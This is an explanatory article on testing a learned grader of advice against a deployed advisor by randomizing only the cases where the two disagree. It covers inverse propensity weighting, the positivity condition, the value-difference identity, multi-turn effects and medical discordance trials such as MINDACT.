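# Randomizing advice where a learned grader disagrees with the deployed advisor

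## Why ordinary logs cannot test a grader of advice

An advice system takes a request, along with what it knows about the person or problem, and returns a recommendation. Examples include customer-support agents, clinical decision aids, and general chatbots that people ask about their careers or health. Developers often train a second model to score possible recommendations, and eventually find that its top-scoring recommendation differs from the deployed system's. They cannot tell from ordinary logs which of the two is better, so they need an experiment. In disagreement-targeted randomization, the system serves the scoring model's choice in a random subset of the cases where the two differ, and the developers compare the outcomes.

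A case, x, is one request for advice, together with everything the system knows about it before giving any. (Researchers who study contextual bandits, which are problems of repeated choice where only the chosen option's result is revealed, call this a context.) The deployed advisor is the system in service, and it gives one piece of advice, a0(x), in case x. A learned grader is a trained model that assigns a score g(x,a) to each candidate piece of advice a. It may be a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, or a model judge, which is a language model that scores answers against written criteria. The grader's preferred advice, ag(x), is the candidate with the highest score, and the grader-following policy always gives that advice.

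The disagreement set, D, contains the cases where ag(x) differs from a0(x). The disagreement rate, d, is the share of all cases that fall in D, and the remaining cases make up the agreement region. The outcome, Y, is measured some time after the advice. The mean outcome μ(x,a) is the expected value of Y if the system serves advice a in case x. In a disagreement case, the grader is right if μ(x,ag(x)) is higher than μ(x,a0(x)).

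### Advice judged by its outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured such an outcome in 16 clinics in Kenya. A tool built on the language model GPT-4o read what clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) typed into the patient record and gave suggestions on diagnosis and treatment. The researchers randomized 103 officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. A panel of family physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, then judged which patients had treatment failure within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms, an unplanned escalation of care or a missed diagnosis.

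Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for officer and facility, the odds ratio slightly favoured the tool at 0.77, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial established no difference in either direction. The panel also rated the written records of 2,000 visits, where the tool had a clear advantage, with 1.71 times the odds of a better-rated treatment plan. The ratings could still be right, because the team had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure and could have missed a smaller benefit. But someone who had only the ratings would have been much more confident in the tool than the outcomes warrant.

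The trial randomized which officers had the tool, not individual disagreements between the tool and an officer. Its result is therefore an average over visits where the suggestion matched what the officer would have done anyway, visits where it changed the plan, and visits where the officer ignored it. (In 1,000 reviewed cases of the tool's most serious warning, officers fully followed the advice in 195.) This design does not isolate whether the tool's suggestion is better than the officer's own plan when the two differ.

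### A running example

In an invented example, a support service has 100,000 cases, with five possible recommendations in each. Y is 1 if the advice resolves the customer's problem and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Cases | Resolved under the deployed advice | Resolved under the grader's preferred advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement region | 90,000 | 70% | 70% (same advice) |
| Disagreement set | 10,000 | 50% | 55% |

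The deployed advisor resolves 68% of all cases, and the grader-following policy would resolve 68.5%, so the value difference, Δ, is half a percentage point. Where the grader disagrees with the advisor, the grader's choice is better by five points. The service does not know this, because the 55% is the resolution rate for advice it has never given in those cases.

### What a propensity of zero does

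Each row of a log records a case, the advice given and the outcome, but not what would have happened under different advice. *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (Tucker and Joachims, 2022) gives the example of film recommendations, where the log shows whether the user clicked on the film the system offered but contains nothing about the films it could have offered instead.

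How much an analyst can recover depends on the logging policy, the rule, with its probabilities, by which the system chose advice while the data came in. The probability that this rule gives to a piece of advice in a case is the advice's propensity. Write e(x) for the propensity of ag(x) in a disagreement case. If e(x) is known and above zero, inverse propensity weighting makes the log usable. The analyst keeps the rows in which the system served the advice under evaluation, and divides each outcome by that advice's propensity. Suppose the system serves ag(x) in one disagreement case in ten. Each such row then counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar cases in which the customer got something else. On average this gives the right answer, because the chance of seeing the row and the weight on it cancel:

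e(x) × μ(x,ag(x)) / e(x) = μ(x,ag(x))

The method needs no theory of how people respond to advice. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) points out that the method uses only the outcomes and the propensities, and that whoever designs the logging policy controls the propensities.

It does need positivity, the condition that all advice under evaluation had a propensity above zero. (Other names for this are overlap and common support.) An advisor that always gives a0(x) in case x violates it in every disagreement case, since a0(x) has propensity 1 and everything else has propensity 0. For a log of n rows:

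Mean logged outcome in a disagreement case = 1 × μ(x,a0(x)) + 0 × μ(x,ag(x)) = μ(x,a0(x))

Expected number of disagreement rows with ag(x) = n × d × 0 = 0

The quantity of interest cancels out of the first line, and increasing n does not help in the second. The log would look the same whether the grader's preferred advice resolved every disagreement case or none of them. In the running example, the grader-following policy could therefore have a resolution rate anywhere from 63% (0.9 × 70%) to 73% (0.9 × 70% plus the full 10%), compared with 68% for the advisor. A longer log would estimate the 70% and the 50% more precisely, but it would not narrow the ten-point range.

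Software will run the weighting formula on such a log without raising an error, so the failure is easy to miss. Rows from the agreement region get weight 1 and the disagreement set contributes nothing, so the formula returns about 63% when the true value is 68.5%. The standard error still shrinks as the log grows. Averaging only the matching rows gives 70%, which is too high.

Deterministic systems are common. In the online advertising auctions that *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes, the highest bidder always wins, so users have no chance of seeing any other ad. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gives a toy example in which three items are always shown in the same order, so five of the six possible rankings never appear in the log. Analysts sometimes trim the data by dropping the cases that the log doesn't cover. This steadies the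 estimate but, as *DOLCE* (2025) notes, typically changes the population it describes. Here, trimming would drop the cases where the grader disagrees with the advisor, so there would be nothing left to test.

A more serious approach is to fit a model of outcomes. If the advisor gave the same recommendation in other cases, the model can learn how it worked there and extrapolate. But the advisor treated those cases differently for some reason, and the prediction is reliable only if the model accounts for whatever part of that reason affects the outcome. The log has no rows we could use to check this.

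An advisor built on a language model samples its words, so it is never strictly deterministic, but varying the wording of one recommendation still produces no rows for the other four. Treating each full response as its own piece of advice did not solve the problem in the tests reported in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used 4,961 prompts and five systems. Even with stabilized weights, inverse propensity weighting ordered pairs of systems correctly 47% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. The logs held too few responses of the kind that the other systems typically produce, and the probabilities computed for whole responses were unreliable. The paper says the method may still be viable for short outputs or a choice among tools, which is a good reason to define *a* as one of five recommendations and not as a text.

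### Ratings and past choices as substitutes

Since the log lacks the outcomes, developers usually validate a grader against data they already have. The easiest to use are the advisor's own past choices. In the running example, the grader matches these in 90% of cases. A worse grader, whose preferred advice resolved 45% of the disagreement cases, could match them in the same 90%. Developers want to know whether the grader is wrong when it departs from the advisor, but the match rate counts every departure as an error.

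Past replies by human experts are a better reference, but a reply can be correct for reasons that neither an agent nor a grader can see. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, checked 8,680 factual claims that operators had made in a company's customer support. The sources available to the company's AI agent fully supported 74.8% of them. About half of the unresolved claims concerned customer records that were missing from those sources or incomplete in them.

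The same team compared a judge's preference with live results. They trained one version of the agent with an extra reward for following operators' answer templates. A model judge of template conformity, which they had calibrated against human annotations, preferred this version in 74.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. In a nine-day randomized trial with about 3,800 customers per version, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, while the other version closed 84.4%. The team notes that a closed conversation may not mean a solved problem, but the other version also saved more operator time per customer (28.6% against 11.0%), so I see no sign that customers giving up explains the ranking by closure.

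That support is weak, however, because a customer who gives up also uses no operator time. The trial shows a reversal on automation but does not show which version helped customers more.

Human ratings of advice measure how it reads before anyone has acted on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with a language model's help. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. A grader that scores the model's answer has no data on what the user then does with it.

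In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tracked 2,302 people in the UK for two to three weeks after a conversation with GPT-4o. About 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, and an automated grader had found very little of it harmful. Yet they showed no lasting gain in well-being over a control group who had chatted about hobbies. The grader screened for harm, so its scores may have been accurate without predicting whether the advice helped.

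Where researchers have compared scores with later results, the strength of the link varies widely. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to score 60 sales conversations by human agents of a matchmaking platform. Of these conversations, 25 had ended in payment. The overall score had a rank correlation of 0.272 with payment. Among its seven components, the highest correlation was 0.368, while the component for remembering earlier parts of the conversation had a correlation of 0.018. The sample is small, and a customer who already means to buy may make the agent look skilful.

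*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a much closer link for proposed product strategies: a model's overall scores correlated at 0.668 with the results of live tests. *ToolRM* (2025) found an average correlation of 0.84 between reward models' benchmark scores and accuracy on tool-calling tasks, but those were benchmark tasks without users. For reward models used in training, *R-Align* (2026) found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between their accuracy on preference benchmarks and the performance of the systems trained with them. So a developer can't assume that a grader is useless, or that a high correlation found on someone else's task will hold on their own.

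Even a high correlation in the developer's own log would leave the disagreements open. Easy cases tend to get high scores and good outcomes whatever the advice, so g(x,a0(x)) can predict Y well just by separating easy cases from hard ones. The comparison that matters is between two pieces of advice in the same case. Nor does a calibration that holds for the served advice have to hold for other advice. When Landesberg and Narayan calibrated a judge on one system's responses, the calibration carried over to three others and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one. (Their standard of truth was GPT-5's ratings, so this was only the distance between two models.)

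Selection makes the problem worse because the grader's preferred advice is the top scorer of five candidates, and a candidate that the grader overrates is more likely to score highest. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a social chatbot, gives an example. The reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, above the 50–65% typical of successful versions. But in the live test, one measure of engagement rose by 0.05% and the other fell by 2.9%. The developers blamed overfitting to the reward model. Most of the versions they deployed raised engagement, so the reward model was generally informative but failed where they had optimized hardest against it.

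### Two ways to get the missing outcomes

To observe the outcomes of ag(x) in disagreement cases, the developers have to serve it there, and they can do this in two ways. They can explore everywhere at a low rate, occasionally replacing a0(x) with a random alternative, as recommender systems often do. Or they can explore only where the grader disagrees, and serve ag(x). Suppose the service can make 1,000 exploratory serves, in which the customer is randomly given something other than a0(x). If these are spread evenly over all 100,000 cases and the four alternatives in each, about 100 fall in the disagreement set, and about 25 of those serve ag(x). With e(x) = 0.1 in the disagreement set and no exploration elsewhere, all 1,000 serve ag(x). In a simulation with 10,000 possible actions, Douglas and colleagues found that 1,000 observations concentrated on ten promising actions matched the accuracy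 of 100,000 spread uniformly. However, broad exploration also produces outcomes for advice that neither the advisor nor the grader prefers, including in the agreement region, where an alternative may be better than the advice they agree on.

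## Why only disagreements decide between advisor and grader

An experiment confined to the disagreement set leaves out 90,000 of the service's 100,000 cases. This loses no information for choosing between the advisor and the grader, because the two policies give the same advice in those cases. Any difference in their results must come from the other 10,000.

### The identity

The value difference is the average gap between the two mean outcomes:

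Δ = E[μ(x,ag(x)) − μ(x,a0(x))]

E stands for the average over cases as they arrive. Let 1{x in D} equal 1 in a disagreement case and 0 in any other. Every case lies either inside D or outside it, so the average splits in two:

Δ = E[1{x in D}(μ(x,ag(x)) − μ(x,a0(x)))] + E[1{x not in D}(μ(x,ag(x)) − μ(x,a0(x)))]

Outside D, ag(x) and a0(x) are by definition the same piece of advice, so the subtraction takes a number away from itself and that half of the sum is zero. This leaves the average, over all cases, of a quantity that is zero outside D. Such an average equals the share of cases in D times the average within D:

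Δ = E[1{x in D}(μ(x,ag(x)) − μ(x,a0(x)))] = d × (mean gap within D)

In the running example, 0.10 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.005. Switching to the grader's preferred advice would resolve 500 more cases in 100,000.

The shared advice cancels exactly in each case, whether or not it is good, so nobody needs to know how good it is. Δ would still be half a percentage point whether that advice resolved 20% or 95% of the cases in the agreement region.

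If the service ran an ordinary A/B test with half of all customers on each system, about 45,000 agreement cases on each side would get identical advice, but their resolution rates would still differ a little by chance. That difference would not cancel when an analyst compared the two overall rates, so it would add noise to the result without adding information about Δ.

The identity bounds Δ even before anyone runs an experiment. When Y lies between 0 and 1, the gap in any one case is at most 1, so Δ lies between −d and d. Developers can find d by running the grader on old cases. If it disagrees with the advisor in 0.5% of them, switching can change the overall resolution rate by at most 0.5 percentage points.

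The identity also holds for any part of D. Suppose the five-point gap is an average over 6,000 cases where the grader's choice is better by 15 points and 4,000 where it is worse by 10. Following the grader everywhere gains 0.5 points overall, but following it only in the first 6,000 cases would gain 0.06 × 0.15, or 0.9 points. A positive Δ is therefore a reason to prefer the grader to the advisor if those are the only two options, but a rule that overrides the advisor more selectively could do better.

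### The full value of following the grader

Δ is enough for choosing between the two policies, but developers may also want to know how many cases the new policy would resolve in total. They can work this out too. The logs already contain outcomes for ag(x) throughout the agreement region, because the advisor has been serving that same advice there with propensity 1. Only the disagreement set needs new data:

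Value of the grader-following policy = 0.90 × 70% + 0.10 × 55% = 68.5%

Adding Δ to the advisor's own 68% gives the same answer. In every agreement case, four of the five recommendations have propensity zero, but positivity still holds because neither policy would give any of those four. It would fail for a third policy that gave one of them. The 70% and the 55% must describe the same mix of cases, so an analyst should check that the customers and their problems are similar before combining last winter's logs with this summer's experiment.

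Cases where the advisor and grader agree cancel out of the comparison only if customers respond to the same advice in the same way under both versions. They might not if the new version took ten seconds longer to reply, or told them that two systems had independently reached the recommendation. The simplest precaution is to keep the presentation identical. If that isn't possible, the definition of *a* should include the presentation, and apparent agreements that are presented differently then count as disagreements.

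### Advice that changes later cases

So far, we have assumed that the outcome of a case depends only on the advice in that case, and that the same cases arrive whichever policy is deployed. Neither assumption holds when help extends over several turns of a conversation.

In an invented two-turn conversation, the advisor and the grader disagree in the first turn and agree in the second. In the first turn, the grader's choice resolves the customer's question five percentage points more often, but the first reply also affects what the customer asks next. After the advisor's reply, 30% of customers have an easy follow-up question and 70% have a hard one. After the grader's choice, only 10% have the easy one. In the second turn, the advice they agree on resolves the easy question 80% of the time and the hard one 40% of the time.

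| | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 50% | 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52% |
| Grader's preferred advice | 55% | 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44% |

An analyst who treated each turn as a separate case would leave out the second turn, because the advice there is the same, and report that the grader is better by five points. Over both turns, the grader is worse by three points. The shared advice works equally well for each type of question under both systems, but the mix of second-turn questions differs between them. Returning users create the same problem over a longer period. For example, a customer who once got bad advice may stop following good advice.

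The identity holds again if each case is a whole conversation. The two systems act identically until their first disagreement, so conversations up to that point are the same, on average, under both. The service can randomly assign one of the two systems at the first disagreement, keep the conversation on that system until it ends, and then measure the outcome. The value difference per conversation is the share of conversations that reach a disagreement times the mean gap in final outcomes between the systems in those conversations.

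This makes D larger. If the systems disagree in 10% of turns, independently across turns, then 41% of five-turn conversations contain a disagreement (1 − 0.9⁵). If the unit is a customer over a year, nearly every regular user would be in D, and targeting would save very little.

Interference, where the advice given to one person affects the outcome of another, is harder to correct. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a home-rental platform that tries marketing strategies one after another. Each strategy affects which homes are left when the platform tries the next one.

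A support service has the same problem if one of its five recommendations is a call from a specialist. The specialists might absorb 1,000 extra calls during the experiment. If the service then adopted the grader's preferred advice in all 10,000 disagreement cases, customers could wait days for a call, including those in the agreement region, whose advice had not changed. The agreement region would then contribute to Δ. Randomizing individual cases can't detect this, because customers in both arms of the experiment wait in the same queue. The service could randomize whole weeks or offices instead, but it would then have to compare overall results, which would bring back the chance variation from the agreement region.

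### How far differences are enough

Narang and colleagues study a more general version of the question. They ask how much data it takes to find, with high probability, a policy in a finite set whose value is within ε of the best. They also ask whether it is enough to estimate how the policies differ, without estimating the value of each.

Their measure of difficulty compares the best policy with each rival. Write φ\*(x,a) for the share of the time that the best policy meets case x and gives advice a, φπ(x,a) for the same share under a rival, and φexp(x,a) for the share in the exploration data. The amount of data needed to rule out the rival is roughly

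Σ (φ\*(x,a) − φπ(x,a))² / φexp(x,a), divided by the squared difference in value

where the sum runs over all pairs of case and advice. (If the difference in value is smaller than ε, then ε² takes its place.) Wherever the two policies give the same advice equally often, the numerator is zero, and exploration there contributes nothing.

For contextual bandits, where advice doesn't affect which case comes next, Narang and colleagues prove that this much data is enough, up to logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as ε shrinks. Their proof covers deterministic policies and a finite list of cases. Earlier work had proved that no method can succeed with less data, at least when outcomes have normally distributed noise, but its method required knowing in advance how common each case is. Narang and colleagues remove that requirement. Learning how common the cases are takes some data, but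 the amount depends on how often the two policies disagree, and the exploration needed to compare them already provides enough.

In reinforcement learning, where actions also affect what happens next, they prove that differences are not enough. In their counterexample, two policies take the same first action. It usually leads to a state where the policies act alike again, but with probability at most 3ε it leads to one of two rare states where they differ. One policy acts correctly in the first rare state and wrongly in the second, and the other does the reverse. An experimenter can reach the rare states often by taking other first actions, and so quickly learn which action is right in each. But which policy is better depends on which rare state comes up more often after the shared first action, so the experimenter has to learn the consequences of a decision on which the policies agree.

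In this example, the difference-based measure never exceeds 15, however small ε becomes, but the data any method needs grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. A rate of 1/ε is still much better than the 1/ε² in the known bound for estimating each policy separately. When ε is 0.01, the two rates are 100 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

Narang and colleagues reach the 1/ε rate by learning thoroughly how one reference policy behaves and then estimating only how other policies differ from it. If the reference policy has already run for a long time, as a deployed advisor has, its logs provide that knowledge without extra data collection. The advisor's logs have no outcomes for ag(x) in disagreement cases, but they record how often each situation arises while the advisor is in service. In a multi-turn service, exploring the disagreements would miss these frequencies.

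These results don't transfer directly to a chat service because they assume a finite list of fully observed states, which a free-text conversation doesn't have. The paper also says that its algorithm would need too much computation for most practical uses. The counterexample doesn't depend on the algorithm, though, and is a good reason to check whether advice changes later cases before relying on the identity turn by turn.

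### Discordance trials in medicine

Medical researchers use the same reasoning to compare diagnostic tests. A more accurate test doesn't necessarily help patients. *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* (Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson, 2012) describes a trial of two ways to look for blood clots in the leg. One found 4% more clots, but patients did no better, probably because the extra clots were small and harmless. To find out whether a test helps, researchers have to follow patients through treatment.

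The usual design randomizes patients to test A or test B, treats them according to the result, and compares outcomes. The Kenyan trial of a decision aid also compared two whole groups. Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, explain that such trials have limited power because in many patients both tests would give the same result and lead to the same treatment. Since no patient takes both tests, the researchers can't identify the patients for whom the choice of test mattered.

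In a discordance trial, every patient takes both tests. Patients whose results agree get the treatment that both results indicate. The researchers randomize only patients with conflicting results, half to the treatment indicated by test A and half to the one indicated by test B. The trial tests the hypothesis that the mean outcome among discordant patients is the same whichever test their doctors follow, which means that the mean gap within D is zero. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, suggested the name "randomised discordance trial", though people also call it a "paired design" and use several other names.

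The design works only if every patient can take both tests, neither test affects the other, and both results arrive at about the same time. These conditions can rule out surgical tests. A learned grader meets them easily because it can score all five recommendations without the customer noticing.

Hot and colleagues also point out that the direction of a disagreement matters. It might be wise to follow the new test when it turns a positive result into a negative one, but not the reverse. Two tests with two possible results can disagree in only two ways, but an advisor and a grader choosing among five recommendations can disagree in 20. If these were equally common, 1,000 exploratory serves would give about 50 for each. That is enough to look for a direction in which the grader's choice does much worse, but not to estimate 20 separate effects.

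How much the discordance design reduces the sample size depends on how often the tests disagree. In *Efficiency of Study Designs in Diagnostic Randomized Clinical Trials*, Lu and Gatsonis (2012) compared it with the two-arm design in a formal hypothesis-testing framework. They found it more efficient, by an amount that varied with the discordance rates, and derived sample-size formulas for binary and continuous outcomes. In *Comparing diagnostic tests*, Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2013) worked through one example from the literature in which the discordance design needed just over a quarter as many recruits. Every recruit takes both tests, so the saving in money would be smaller if the tests were expensive.

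Planning such a trial is difficult because researchers have to guess the discordance rate. They first calculate how many discordant patients they need, then divide by that rate to find how many people to test. Elzner, Pepić and colleagues (2025), in *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate*, illustrate this with a hypothetical trial of two imaging tests for blocked fallopian tubes. They assume that following one test succeeds in 58% of discordant cases and following the other in 48%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs 390 discordant women per group, or 780 in total. At a discordance rate of 8.4%, that means testing 9,286 women. Given the accuracy they assume for each test, their formulas allow any rate from 8.4% to about 21%.

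Elzner and colleagues propose recomputing the sample size at a fixed point partway through the trial, using the success rate of all discordant patients without looking at which group each belongs to. Because nobody has compared the groups, the check doesn't give the trial an extra chance of a false positive. In simulations, this adaptive design controlled the error rate and achieved the intended power, while fixed-size trials tended to be too large or too small.

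A support service has to guess less, because it can estimate the disagreement rate by running the grader over old cases and get the advisor's resolution rate within D from the log. It still has to choose the smallest difference it wants to detect, and check during the experiment that new cases resemble the old ones.

### MINDACT

The MINDACT trial is a large example with long follow-up. Between 2007 and 2011 it enrolled 6,693 women with early breast cancer at 112 hospitals in nine European countries to study who needs chemotherapy after surgery. Doctors already used clinical features, such as the tumour's size and grade, to estimate the risk that the cancer would return. A newer test, MammaPrint, estimated it from the activity of 70 genes in the tumour.

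The trial assigned chemotherapy to women with high risk on both the clinical and genomic measures, and no chemotherapy to women with low risk on both. It randomized women whose two results conflicted to follow one result or the other. *70-gene signature as an aid for treatment decisions in early breast cancer* (Piccart, van ’t Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports on the conflicting group of greatest interest, women with high clinical but low genomic risk. This group contained 1,497 randomized patients, or 22% of everyone enrolled. The trial assigned 749 of them to follow the clinical result and receive chemotherapy, and the other 748 to follow the genomic result and go without it.

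The outcome was survival without the cancer spreading to distant parts of the body. After a median of 8.7 years of follow-up, the estimates at eight years were:

| Women with high clinical and low genomic risk | Chemotherapy (clinical result) | No chemotherapy (genomic result) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,497 randomized | 92.0% | 89.4% | 2.6 points |
| Aged 50 or younger (464) | 93.6% | 88.6% | 5.0 points (95% CI −0.5 to 10.4) |
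| Older than 50 (894) | 90.2% | 90.0% | 0.2 points (95% CI −4.0 to 4.4) |

The two age groups include only patients with the most common type of tumour, which is sensitive to hormones and negative for the protein HER2.

On this outcome, the older clinical method gave the better advice. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of spread or death in the two groups over time, was 0.66 in favour of chemotherapy (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.92). Piccart and colleagues still call MINDACT a positive trial because it met its primary aim, which required no comparison group. The aim was to test whether at least 92% of women who skipped chemotherapy because of the genomic result would be alive and free of distant spread after five years, and 95.1% were (95% CI 93.1 to 96.6). The randomized comparison was a secondary aim, and at the five-year analysis it was too imprecise to show whether chemotherapy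 helped. The difference was 1.5 percentage points, with a hazard ratio of 0.78 and a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.21.

So the same trial supports the claims that these women do well without chemotherapy and that they do slightly better with it. Whether the genomic advice is better overall depends on how much chemotherapy burdens the patient, which the outcome only partly includes. *The PROMISe to increase precision in adjuvant therapy for early breast cancer* (2018) compares the 1.5 points with risks of about 0.5% each for severe heart failure and acute leukaemia. Y should be chosen with the same care in an advice experiment, because a grader's advice can lead to worse measured outcomes and still be worth following if it is much cheaper or less unpleasant.

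By the identity, the 2.6-point difference in this group becomes 0.22 × 2.6, or about 0.6 points, across all the women enrolled. A trial comparing overall survival under the two strategies would have had to detect an effect of that size, plus any contribution from women with the opposite conflict, low clinical and high genomic risk. For those women, *The Evolution of Targeted Therapies in Early Hormone Receptor-Positive, HER2-Negative Breast Cancer* (2026) puts the difference between chemotherapy and none at less than one point.

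The average in the first row may hide a difference between age groups. *Multigene signatures for early breast cancer in clinical practice* (2023) calls the five-point benefit in younger women significant and reports that, because of these data, American Society of Clinical Oncology guidelines do not recommend MammaPrint for them. But the interval for that benefit includes zero, and Piccart and colleagues describe the age analysis as exploratory and underpowered. One possible explanation they offer is that chemotherapy can suppress the ovaries in younger women, which may itself slow a hormone-sensitive cancer. The guideline is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for a difference between age groups is weaker than the word "significant" implies.

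### Objections to randomizing only the discordant

Rodger and colleagues prefer trials that randomize everyone, for three reasons. If doctors know at enrolment that a patient's results conflict, this may influence whether she joins the trial and how they treat her. Patients and staff who know about the conflict may also be reluctant to take part. And patients with conflicting results may differ from others in ways that affect their outcomes, so the trial's findings may not generalize.

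Randomizing before testing solves the problems with enrolment. Each patient consents, is assigned to follow test A or test B, and then takes both tests. The assignment matters only if the results conflict. According to Hooper and colleagues, this avoids selection bias. It also lets patients consent while they and their doctors are still uncertain which test is better for them.

Randomizing early can reduce precision if the analysis is careless. Suppose the support service assigns all 100,000 cases in advance, 50,000 to each system, and by chance 5,050 disagreement cases fall on one side and 4,950 on the other. If both systems resolved half of their disagreement cases, dividing the number resolved by 50,000 would give 5.05% and 4.95%, a difference of 0.1 points produced entirely by the uneven split. Estimating d from all the cases and multiplying it by the difference in resolution rates within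 D avoids this. Hooper and colleagues found that an estimate that combines separately estimated quantities, as a decision analysis does, is as precise with randomization before testing as after it. An estimate that treats the data as a conventional trial is also unbiased, but it loses precision when randomization comes first.

In MINDACT, doctors submitted the eligibility checklist before a central computer calculated both risks and allocated the treatment, so they enrolled each woman without knowing what her treatment would be. But they learned both risk results afterwards, and neither they nor the patients were blind to the treatment. Of the 748 women assigned to no chemotherapy, the primary analysis counted only the 644 who kept to that assignment and whose risk category was not later corrected. The table above includes all 748, which preserves the randomized comparison.

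Researchers can stop knowledge of the conflict from affecting treatment by revealing only one test result. In the random-disclosure design that Hot and colleagues describe, every patient takes both tests and the doctor sees the result of one, chosen at random. Rodger and colleagues describe a blinded trial of this kind. Researchers can analyze its data for all patients, as in a conventional trial, and separately for those whose results disagree.

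An automated advice service can easily do this by computing both recommendations and showing the customer one. It is harder when staff pass on the advice, because someone who sees both recommendations, or a label marking the case as a disagreement, may take extra care or substitute their own judgement. The service should show staff a single recommendation without the label, and if they override it, the case should stay in its randomly assigned group.

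Discordant patients differ from the rest, and in the running example their cases are harder, but this does not bias the estimate of Δ. Theirs are the only cases in which switching policies would change the advice, so the effect among them is the one the developers need. It would be a mistake to apply the five-point gap to cases where the models agree, or to keep using it after retraining either model. Retraining changes which cases are in D, and the new disagreements may be ones where the grader is wrong.

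## Deciding what counts as a disagreement

The disagreement rate and the mean gap within D both depend on which cases count as disagreements. This is easy to settle in the running example, where both systems choose from the same five recommendations and disagree whenever their choices differ. Most services, however, have to decide which candidates the grader scores, how it picks among them, when two differently worded answers are the same advice, and how big a difference in score is worth acting on. These decisions define the grader-following policy, so changing any of them changes what the experiment measures.

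### Where the candidates come from

A grader can only choose from advice that another source has proposed. The simplest source is a fixed menu, like the five recommendations in the running example. The grader scores every recommendation on the menu in each case, and each one comes up often enough for developers to see how it performs.

Some menus are too long to score in full, and some vary from case to case. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft bot with both problems. When a user typed a question, search components retrieved a short list of possible solutions that depended on the question. When a user asked for help from a Windows settings page, a model cut about 3,000 available solutions to at most 18, and the bot then suggested up to six. A grader that scored only the solutions on this shortlist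 could never rank any of the others first. Replacing the component that proposes candidates can therefore change ag(x) even if the grader stays the same.

If the advisor is a language model, developers can sample it several times and let the grader choose among the answers, a method called best-of-N. This keeps the candidates close to what the advisor already says, but it also limits how often the grader can disagree. If the advisor gives its usual recommendation 98% of the time, five samples include an alternative in only about 10% of cases (1 − 0.98⁵), so the grader can't disagree more often than that, however bad the usual recommendation is.

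Using a different model to propose candidates removes this limit. But that model's answers may also differ in length or tone, and a grader that tends to give long answers higher scores might then rate them higher because of their length, not their advice.

The candidates must include a0(x), whatever their source. If the developers leave it out, the grader disagrees in every case, even when it would have given a0(x) the highest score.

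Rules that forbid some advice should apply before the grader picks. For example, the Microsoft bot had to respect any request for a human agent. In its original design, other components could also override a model's choice afterwards. Karampatziakis and colleagues call this perhaps the worst arrangement for learning from logs, because the probability of the advice the user finally received is hard to work out.

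### How the grader picks

The grader picks the candidate with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. As *Whether or Where?* (2026) notes for best-of-N selection, any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves the choice unchanged. But the scores must be comparable across candidates. In the Microsoft bot, each retrieval method scored its candidates on its own uncalibrated scale, so taking the highest raw score would have favoured whichever method used the largest numbers.

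Ties are common when a model judge gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 5. It is better to keep a0(x) whenever it ties for the top score than to break ties at random, as best-of-N analyses often assume the system does. Random tie-breaking would create disagreements where the grader gives both answers the same score. If all five candidates get a 4, it picks something other than a0(x) four times in five.

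### When two texts give the same advice

Two free-text answers almost never match word for word, so comparing strings would put nearly every case in D. A common alternative is to have a language model check whether each answer implies the other, and to treat them as equivalent if so. Grouping answers by meaning can still go wrong. In one example from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (OATML, Oxford, 2024), the method separated answers that gave a specific date from answers that gave only the year, and so treated the model as uncertain.

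Whether two pieces of advice disagree depends on whether the customer would do the same thing after reading either one. "Restart the router" and "unplug the router, wait 30 seconds and plug it back in" can lead to different actions, even though they seem equivalent, because some customers told only to restart it will do so in a way that doesn't clear the fault. Developers have to decide whether to test that difference.

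The comparison can make two kinds of mistake, with different consequences. If it separates two texts that give the same advice, it adds cases to D in which the true gap is zero. The estimate of Δ is still valid, but the service wastes exploratory serves on those cases. If it merges two texts that give different advice, the experiment never tests the difference. This does no harm as long as the policy that the service eventually deploys keeps the advisor's text in merged cases. If that policy uses the grader's text instead, the service will give untested advice in cases that it recorded as agreements.

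A service can avoid most of these problems by classifying every text into one of a few recommendations and having the same model write the final message, whichever system chose the recommendation. The two arms then differ in what they recommend but not in style.

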